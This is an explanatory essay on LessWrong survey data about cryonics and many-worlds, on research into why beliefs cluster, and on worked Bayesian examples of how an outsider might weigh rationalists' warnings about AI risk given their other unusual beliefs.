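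Age may explain the six-point difference in credence between newcomers and veterans. In the 2014 survey, respondents under 26 put the chance of revival at 27 per cent on average and older ones put it at 18, a larger gap of nine points, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation. Older people also tend to have more money, which might explain why veterans could afford a contract. But the Brain Preservation Foundation found that respondents with higher incomes were, if anything, slightly less interested in cryonics in 2016.

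Local custom is probably the strongest alternative to Alexander's explanation. He described newcomers as people who form a belief and then do what everyone else does. Several commenters replied that veterans may do the same, but now follow their friends on LessWrong. Among those friends, having a cryonics contract is normal and even admirable.

The writer Gwern Branwen tried to settle the matter in *LessWrong and cryonics* by pooling the surveys from 2009 to 2014 and removing, where he could, people who had answered before. This left 3,920 responses, but 36 per cent lacked an answer on karma, credence or sign-up status. Among the rest, karma had a correlation of −0.04 with credence and 0.06 with willingness to sign up. Both correlations have the sign that Alexander's theory predicts, but they are close to zero. Credence and willingness to sign up were more strongly correlated, at 0.27, but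 credence still accounted for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation in willingness.

Half the respondents had no karma and one had 15,000 points, so the raw correlations may understate karma's importance. Gwern planned to correct for this and to compare two models. In one, experience affects sign-ups only by changing people's credence. In the other, it also affects sign-ups directly, as Alexander thought. The published page contains the code for both models but no results, and it ends with a to-do list.

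Later surveys make the puzzle look less strange. In 2016, people who had signed up for cryonics or were considering it gave revival better odds than those who were not interested, as one would expect. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of revival was 17.5 per cent among customers and 5 per cent among people with no interest. People who wanted to sign up but hadn't got round to it gave the highest median, 30 per cent. Alexander no longer endorses his post, according to a note in its comments, which doesn't give his reasons.

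### Why beliefs cluster in other groups

Psychologists have studied a similar question about conspiracy theories. In 1994 the sociologist Ted Goertzel reported a telephone survey in which he asked 348 people in New Jersey about ten theories, including ones about the Kennedy assassination and the origin of AIDS. People who believed one were more likely to believe the others, even when the subjects were unrelated. Believers also tended to trust other people less and feel less secure in their jobs. Later surveys in many countries have found the same correlation between beliefs, so Yudkowsky's guess that a general contrarian tendency exists was reasonable.

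In a 2011 study, Viren Swami and his colleagues tested whether such beliefs come from a person's character or from other people. They made up a conspiracy theory about the energy drink Red Bull and found that Austrians who believed existing conspiracy theories were more inclined to accept it. They couldn't have picked up the invented theory from friends or a favourite author, so their readiness to believe it must have come from something more general.

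Correlations of this kind are easy to over-interpret. Michael Wood and his colleagues reported in 2012 that people who thought Princess Diana had been murdered were also more likely to think she had faked her own death. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and his colleagues argued in 2023 that the correlation came mainly from the many people who rejected both theories. If half of a group give two claims a probability of 0 per cent and the other half give both 30 per cent, the correlation is perfect, although nobody thinks either claim is likely. LessWrong's science-fiction cluster could have arisen in the same way, if a few people dismissed everything on the list and the rest kept an open mind.

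Social influence can also produce clusters, even when character plays no part. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a grid of villages, each with a few cultural features that were initially random. At each step a village might copy one more feature from a neighbour, and this was more likely the more features they already shared. After many steps the grid usually settled into a few regions, each with a uniform culture. Anyone who then surveyed the villages would find their features strongly correlated, though nothing in the model connects one feature with another.

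Michael Macy and his colleagues saw something similar in a 2019 experiment with several thousand Americans. They divided participants into separate groups and asked for their opinions on new issues that were not yet associated with either party. In most groups, people could see whether Democrats or Republicans had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. Democrats ended up supporting some positions in one group that they opposed in another, depending largely on what the first few people said. Yudkowsky and Hanson, as early voices on LessWrong, may have had a similar influence there.

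Veterans are more confident than newcomers about many-worlds, but the evidence on cryonics suggests that they are less confident or no different. If members had simply copied Yudkowsky, veterans should be more confident about both. They may still have copied the practice of signing up for cryonics. Gwern's graph of the pooled data suggests that estimates of revival vary less as karma rises and settle at around 12 per cent, by his estimate. People who influence each other would converge in this way, but so would people who had all studied the same evidence, and the graph may exaggerate the effect because few respondents had much karma. If veterans did converge, their estimate was far below the 80 to 90 per cent chance that Yudkowsky had given the core technology of working.

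Swami's method might separate the two explanations. A survey could include a few contrarian claims, some true and some false, that nobody on LessWrong has discussed. If veterans accepted more of both kinds than outsiders did, that would suggest a general taste for odd ideas. If they accepted mainly the true ones, that would be the first real evidence for Yudkowsky's correct contrarian cluster.

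## How much an outsider should discount

An outsider who knows roughly who holds each belief and what experts think of it can estimate how much weight to give the believers' views on AI. The numbers below are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones, but working through them shows which assumptions matter.

### Two kinds of source

Suppose anyone who vouches for odd claims is one of two kinds. A discerning source endorses 60 per cent of the true odd claims he meets and 5 per cent of the false ones. An indiscriminate source endorses 40 per cent of odd claims, whether they are true or false. The outsider can't tell which kind she is listening to, and gives a probability of 0.3 that he is discerning and 0.7 that he is indiscriminate. Before she hears from him, her credence in AI risk is 0.10.

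If AI risk is real, the probability that he endorses it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. If it isn't, the probability is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.295. His endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.46/0.295, or 1.56. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 1.56:9, which is a credence of about 0.15.

Now she learns that he also holds two companion beliefs, each of which experts give a credence of only 0.2. A discerning source would endorse such a belief with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, and an indiscriminate one with probability 0.4. Holding one of these beliefs therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, and holding both has a ratio of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The odds that he is discerning fall from 3:7 to 0.48:7, or a probability of 0.064. She then repeats the first calculation with 0.064 in place of 0.3. The likelihood ratio of his endorsement is now only 1.09, and her credence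 in AI risk is about 0.11.

If experts instead gave each companion belief a probability of 0.95, a discerning source would endorse it with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5725. The ratio is 1.43 for one belief and 2.05 for two, so the odds that he is discerning rise to 6.15:7. If he copied both of the beliefs that experts gave 0.2 from one author, they count as a single belief, so the ratio is 0.4 and the odds are 1.2:7.

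| What the outsider knows about the source | Chance he is discerning | Chance he endorses AI risk if it is real | Chance he endorses it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her credence in AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that he endorses AI risk | 0.30 | 0.460 | 0.295 | 1.56 | 0.15 |
| Also holds two beliefs that experts put at 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.413 | 0.378 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Copied those two beliefs from one author | 0.146 | 0.429 | 0.349 | 1.23 | 0.12 |
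| Also holds two beliefs that experts put at 0.95 | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.236 | 2.09 | 0.19 |

A figure of 0.2 is probably too harsh for the actual package. An earlier rough estimate put the probability of many-worlds at 0.35, and the median neuroscientist gave about 0.4 to the premise that a well-preserved brain keeps readable memories. Those figures leave the outsider at 0.12 even if the source reached both beliefs separately. A cryonics contract by itself should hardly count against the source.

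### Why the credence stays above 0.10

Each further belief that experts doubt makes it less likely that the source is discerning. But even a source who is certainly indiscriminate would endorse AI risk 40 per cent of the time whether or not it is real, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the outsider's probability would return to 0.10. The package can therefore make the source's testimony nearly uninformative without making it evidence that AI is safe.

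Critics are right that someone who raised her credence to 0.15 on his word should lower it when she hears about his other beliefs. This removes the increase that came from trusting him, so someone who never relied on him shouldn't lower her credence at all. The outsider must still check that 0.10 really was her starting point. If she got that figure from books by rationalists, it already includes their testimony, and it may fall below 0.10 when she stops trusting them.

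The source's endorsement would lower her credence below 0.10 only if he were more likely to endorse a false odd claim than a true one. For instance, if he endorsed 30 per cent of true odd claims and 45 per cent of false ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.67 and her credence would fall to about 0.07.

The philosopher Adam Piovarchy (2023) argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* that anti-reliable people, whose answers are regularly the opposite of the truth, are rare. He distinguishes them from unreliable people, whose answers have little to do with the truth. He was answering colleagues who think that agreement from disreputable people is a reason to doubt one's own belief. Someone who knows nothing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. To get nearly all of them wrong, he would have to follow the evidence as closely as an expert does.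 Piovarchy thinks we overlook this because ignorant people get almost no open questions right, such as who the president is, and we imagine that they would do as badly on true-or-false questions.

One of his examples is Charles, a university security guard who thinks the scientists there are part of a conspiracy, so he listens to their talks and believes the opposite. If you couldn't attend the talks, you could do well by disbelieving Charles, but only because you could infer from his beliefs what the scientists had said. An outsider who already knows what the experts think learns nothing more from him.

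The same reasoning applies to a blogger who embraces claims because experts reject them. His enthusiasm for a claim is a sign that experts doubt it, but the outsider has already allowed for their doubts in her 0.10. If she also counted his enthusiasm against the claim, she would be counting those doubts twice.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a similar model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic version, a reliable source always reports the truth, which means one proven mistake shows that a source is unreliable. The discerning source here misses some truths and accepts a few falsehoods, because their rule suits a broken thermometer better than a person. Their unreliable source gives a positive report with a fixed probability whether or not the claim is true, so its reports, like those of the indiscriminate source here, carry no information about whether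 the claim is true.

### How poor judges behave

Whether the package lowers trust at all depends on the assumption that indiscriminate people endorse 40 per cent of odd claims. If they mostly follow the crowd instead and endorse only 10 per cent, holding an odd belief can be evidence that a source is discerning. A discerning source endorses 16 per cent of claims to which experts give a probability of 0.2, so the likelihood ratio for holding one is 1.6. The source's endorsement of AI risk alone would then raise the outsider's probability for it from 0.10 to 0.25, and learning of his two doubtful beliefs would raise it further, to 0.35.

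The favourable and unfavourable readings of the package therefore assume different things about people with poor judgment. If most of them are conformists, defending an unpopular idea is some evidence of having thought about it, but if most are enthusiasts who accept whatever sounds exciting, it is a bad sign. Conformists may well be more common in the general public. But a website devoted to unorthodox ideas attracts enthusiasts, and in LessWrong's 2012 survey, people who favoured many-worlds and cryonics also tended to believe in aliens and the simulation idea. For a source from that community, 40 per cent is probably closer to the right figure than 10.

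The odd claims a source has rejected are also evidence of how discerning he is. A discerning source rejects 95 per cent of false odd claims and an indiscriminate one rejects 60 per cent, so each correct rejection favours discernment by a likelihood ratio of 1.58. If the source with two 0.2 beliefs has also rejected two false claims, the chance that he is discerning rises from 0.064 to about 0.15, and the outsider's credence in AI risk goes back up to 0.12. Lists of a group's strange beliefs leave these rejections out. A rejection counts for much only if the claim was tempting to people like him. Alexander's rejection of psychic powers, despite the impressive statistics, is better evidence of discernment than rejecting a flat Earth.

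### Skill in one field and skill in another

So far we have assumed that the source is equally discerning on every subject. If skill in one field doesn't predict skill in another, his views on physics and cryonics are irrelevant, and the outsider should stay at 0.15.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is an even chance that judgment carries over from the companion beliefs to AI, and that otherwise the outsider goes back to her original 0.3. For a source with two 0.2 beliefs, the chance that he is discerning about AI is 0.5 × 0.064 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.18. Her credence in AI risk is then about 0.13, compared with about 0.17 for a source with two 0.95 beliefs, so both the discount and the bonus are smaller than if judgment always carried over.

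A critic who trusts Yudkowsky's warning about AI less because he believes in many-worlds has to assume that someone's judgment on one subject is evidence of their judgment on another. An admirer who trusts the warning more because he was right about the Bank of Japan has to assume the same thing, and both have to apply the assumption even when it hurts their case.

It also matters why the source was wrong. Finnur Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* gives an argument for distrusting people on one subject because they were wrong about an unrelated one. A false belief comes from bad reasoning, misleading evidence or both. Someone who confuses correlation with causation in one debate is likely to do it in another, and someone who trusted a misleading source may still be relying on it or may choose the next one just as badly.

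He recognises that neither inference always works. A person who fails at very hard mathematics may still understand other people's motives well, and a person who has been misled about climate change may have accurate information about his own bank account. He also answers the objection that the mistake might just have come from a bad day. Unless the outsider is certain that it did, she still has some reason to expect another mistake.

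For the rationalist community, misleading evidence is a greater worry than bad reasoning. A reader of Yudkowsky's physics essays may have reasoned well from what they told him, but they left out most of the rivals to many-worlds. If he also learned about AI from Yudkowsky, the outsider should ask what Yudkowsky left out there. The mistake about physics is a much weaker reason to discount the reader's views on AI if he works in the field and has read critics of the case for AI risk.

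### Ten people who agree

Whether the endorsements are independent makes more difference than any other assumption in the model. A single endorsement in the first calculation had a likelihood ratio of 1.56. If ten people of unknown quality had each come to endorse AI risk separately, the combined ratio would be 1.56 to the tenth power, or about 85, and the outsider's probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.90. If nine of the ten had simply repeated what the first one said, it should rise only to 0.15.

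If the ten each held two beliefs with a probability of 0.2, and had also reached those beliefs separately, the ratio for each endorsement would be 1.09, and all ten together would raise the outsider's probability only to 0.21. Endorsements from people with such beliefs can still count as evidence if the people are independent, but they count for much less than endorsements from people without them.

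Most members fall between copying others' beliefs and forming their own independently. Someone who hears an argument from a friend, spends a year trying to refute it and fails is not just repeating it. The surveys suggest that time in the community affected some of readers' beliefs, but that readers did not simply absorb the founders' opinions. A hundred such readers might be worth three or four independent judges, or ten, and no survey so far can show which.

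Agreement from a single source can occasionally be valuable. Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which several matching reports from one instrument support a hypothesis better than reports from several instruments, because the match increases trust in the instrument. This works only if each report is a new chance for the instrument to go wrong, so it doesn't apply to readers who merely repeat an essay's conclusion.

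### Being right about everything

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in politics. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), Hrishikesh Joshi observes that Americans' opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and gun control tend to go together, although a view on one doesn't commit anyone to a view on the others. He cites a survey of 406 people on nine such issues, in which a single dimension, roughly left to right, accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in answers.

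Joshi imagines a quiz on difficult physics. Physicists would mostly agree because they would mostly be right, while other people's guesses would be scattered. Political opinions form two clusters, and on the issues that divide them, if one side is consistently right, the other is consistently wrong. An engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every landing calculation wrong, but it is hard to think of anything that would make people wrong about abortion, wages and guns together. Joshi thinks it is more likely that neither side is consistently right, and argues that committed partisans should be less sure of themselves.

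The rationalists' package only partly fits this picture. Most people have no opinion about many-worlds, so there is no opposing cluster that has to be wrong about everything. If the rationalists were right on every point, physicists, cryobiologists and AI researchers would each have made a mistake in their own field. That is less strange than one group making all the mistakes, but it still requires three separate mistakes. If each group independently had a 0.2 chance of being wrong, the probability that all three were wrong would be 0.008. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of the whole package, but it doesn't lower the probability of any single belief below 0.2.

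Joshi makes an exception for people whose views all follow from one principle, such as libertarians and Marxists. Their views may be wrong, but holding them together isn't suspicious in itself. Yudkowsky could claim this exception if all his beliefs followed from strong Bayesianism. But the cases for cryonics and AI risk don't depend on it, so the exception covers little of the package.

In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden replies that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. In his model, some people think for themselves and are right more often than not on each question, while others copy all of a leader's answers. If 10,000 independent thinkers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of ten questions, about 60 will get all ten right. About 40 will give any particular set of answers with one mistake, and about one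 person will get everything wrong. The most common set of answers is therefore the correct one. If there is a second cluster, it probably consists of people who copied a leader.

Someone at the centre of one of two such clusters has a roughly even chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6 per cent for a randomly chosen person. But Hedden thinks a member with no other evidence should have a credence of only about 0.5 in each answer on the questions where the clusters disagree.

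His conclusion depends on independent thinkers doing better than chance on every question. That is plausible for a fairly informed public choosing between two familiar policies, but much less so for amateurs who take up claims that specialists reject. The indiscriminate source in the outsider's calculation does no better than chance, and the beliefs of a population of such people would not cluster around the truth.

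Hedden suggests two ways to tell the clusters apart. First, people who remember copying a leader should conclude they are in the wrong cluster. Second, independent thinkers should form a cone, with many people at the correct answers and steadily fewer further away, while people who copy everything should form a tight column. LessWrong's readers are spread widely on many-worlds and cryonics, so they don't look like a column. But Hedden admits that people who copy a leader on only some questions would also form a cone, so the test can't rule out influence.

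Dellsén's simpler reply to Joshi is that one side could be wrong about many unrelated things because its newspapers are bad, without its members having any peculiar psychology. People also don't have to think their own side infallible to trust it. If a weather forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time, it makes sense to believe him every day, even though he will certainly be wrong on some days. Similarly, an outsider can think a source is worth hearing on each subject while being sure it is wrong about some of them.

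### Likeness and skill

The outsider has been judging the companion beliefs by what experts think of them, but people more often use their own opinions. Adam Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that if you regard someone as your equal on a question, you should give their conclusion as much weight as your own. This seems to require people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject, because equally clever people disagree about them.

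Elga answers that we seldom regard our opponents in such disputes as equals. McGlynn (2007) recounts Elga's example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education. But to judge whether Beth is as likely to be right as she is, Ann has to set aside the arguments about abortion and look at Beth's other views. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about many related moral questions, so she doesn't count Beth as an equal on this one.

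This way of judging people is reasonable if Ann's other opinions are well founded. But Beth can reason the same way about Ann, and both will end up trusting only people who agree with them. The outsider faces a milder version of this problem. If she gives cryonics a credence of 0.01 because she finds it repellent, she will think less of its supporters than if she had looked up neuroscientists' opinions, which are imperfect but don't depend on her taste.

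Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested what people do when those most like them are not the most skilled at a task. As the researchers explain in The New York Times' *Would You Go to a Republican Doctor* (2018), participants sorted 204 coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", a made-up category that had nothing to do with politics. Participants could repeatedly see how other people sorted the shapes and what political opinions those people held. They then chose whom to ask for advice, with a reward for correct answers.

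Marks and colleagues found that participants thought people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes. Participants went to these people for advice even when others were more accurate, and their advice influenced participants more. The researchers found the same pattern in a second sample.

Such a preference can lead to many more mistakes. If one adviser is right about 80 per cent of the shapes and another only guesses, someone who follows the first will sort about 163 of the 204 correctly, and someone who follows the second about 102. It would not take long to tell the two apart. An adviser who gets 16 of his first 20 shapes right is about 47 times more likely to be the good one than the guesser, and after that his politics should hardly matter.

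The participants were not necessarily being tribal. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people who only want the truth may trust members of their own party because they infer that those people are more likely to be right. If you think your own political views are correct, you will naturally think that people who share them have good judgment. This inference resembles Dellsén's, and it could be sensible on a related subject when you know nothing else about them. But it is a weak justification in the shape experiment, because participants could see how well each adviser did.

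Someone who dislikes the rationalists' politics or finds them arrogant can easily mistake that dislike for a judgment about their reliability, and discount their warning as a result. A reader who shares their taste for science fiction can make the opposite mistake. One check is to imagine that a person one likes had the same record, and see whether the discount changes.

### When the outsider has read the argument

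An outsider who reads the argument for AI risk and can judge it needs to rely less on the source. Suppose the argument raises her probability from 0.10 to 0.30. Applying the full likelihood ratio of 1.56 for the source's endorsement would then raise it to 0.40, but that would count the argument twice, since the source endorses AI risk largely because of it. The endorsement should now move her only to the extent that the source knows something she doesn't, for example from having worked with the systems or spent years looking for flaws. If that knowledge is worth a ratio of 1.05, she ends up at 0.31.

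She also has to consider how good she is at judging such arguments. David Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) discusses the principle that people's confidence should reflect the evidence of their own fallibility. In one of his examples, a man in a sealed chamber does a calculation and is sure of the answer. He then learns that the chamber has too little oxygen for people to think clearly, although they feel clear-headed. He should become less confident, even if he can't find a mistake.

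A skilled writer can make a bad argument about the far future hard to resist, even though such arguments don't impair people as a lack of oxygen does. Suppose the argument would convince the outsider 80 per cent of the time if AI risk is real and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which should raise her probability that the risk is real from 0.10 to 0.18. If she knows the subject well enough that the argument would convince her only 10 per cent of the time when the risk isn't real, the ratio is 8 and her probability should rise to 0.47. The same essay can therefore justify a much larger change of mind in a reader who knows the subject well.

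Christensen points out that his principle is itself controversial in philosophy, so anyone who follows it should doubt it. He still thinks following it can be rational, and in practice the outsider doesn't need to settle the matter. She can check how often long arguments have convinced her of something she later gave up. If she has never kept count, 40 per cent may be roughly right.

### A procedure

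An outsider who wants to work out her own discount can take the following steps in order.

1. Separate the premises from the companion beliefs. If a premise fails, the conclusion itself becomes less likely, and her credence may fall below its starting point. Suppose she thinks a sudden jump in AI ability has a 20 per cent chance, and that disaster has a 25 per cent chance with a jump and about 6 per cent without one. Her total is 0.10. If she becomes certain that there will be no jump, it falls to about 0.06, whoever made the argument. Companion beliefs such as many-worlds and cryonics can't have this effect.

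2. Score confidence as well as direction. Suppose many-worlds has a 35 per cent chance of being true. A person who gives it 99 per cent should expect a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better, while someone who gives it 50 per cent will get 0.25. It would be unfair to treat them as having made the same mistake. The score also affects how she should read a forecast about AI. If only 60 per cent of the things a person calls 95 per cent certain turn out to be true, she should hear his "95 per cent" as 60 at most, and then decide how much weight to give him.

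3. Count independent origins. For each person who vouches for AI risk, she should ask where the belief came from and what would have made that person reject it. The answer may differ from claim to claim, as Hinton's did on timing and on danger. Beliefs or endorsements that come from the same essay count only once.

4. Prefer claims that somebody can check. In the model, endorsing an odd claim that turned out to be true has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the source's favour. Endorsing one that turned out to be false has a ratio of 0.05/0.4, or 1 to 8 against him. Five successes therefore don't quite make up for one failure. A few settled cases are worth more than a long quarrel over the interpretation of quantum mechanics, provided that neither the source nor his critics picked them. Forecasts about AI are the best ones to use, because they don't depend on whether judgment carries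 over from another field.

5. Read the argument. She should do this even if the first four steps have left the source with almost no credibility, since an indiscriminate person can still pass on a good argument. She should write down her credence beforehand, read the best critic as well as the best advocate, and note which premise she would most like an expert to check. She can then put that question to someone who knows the field and had no part in writing the argument.
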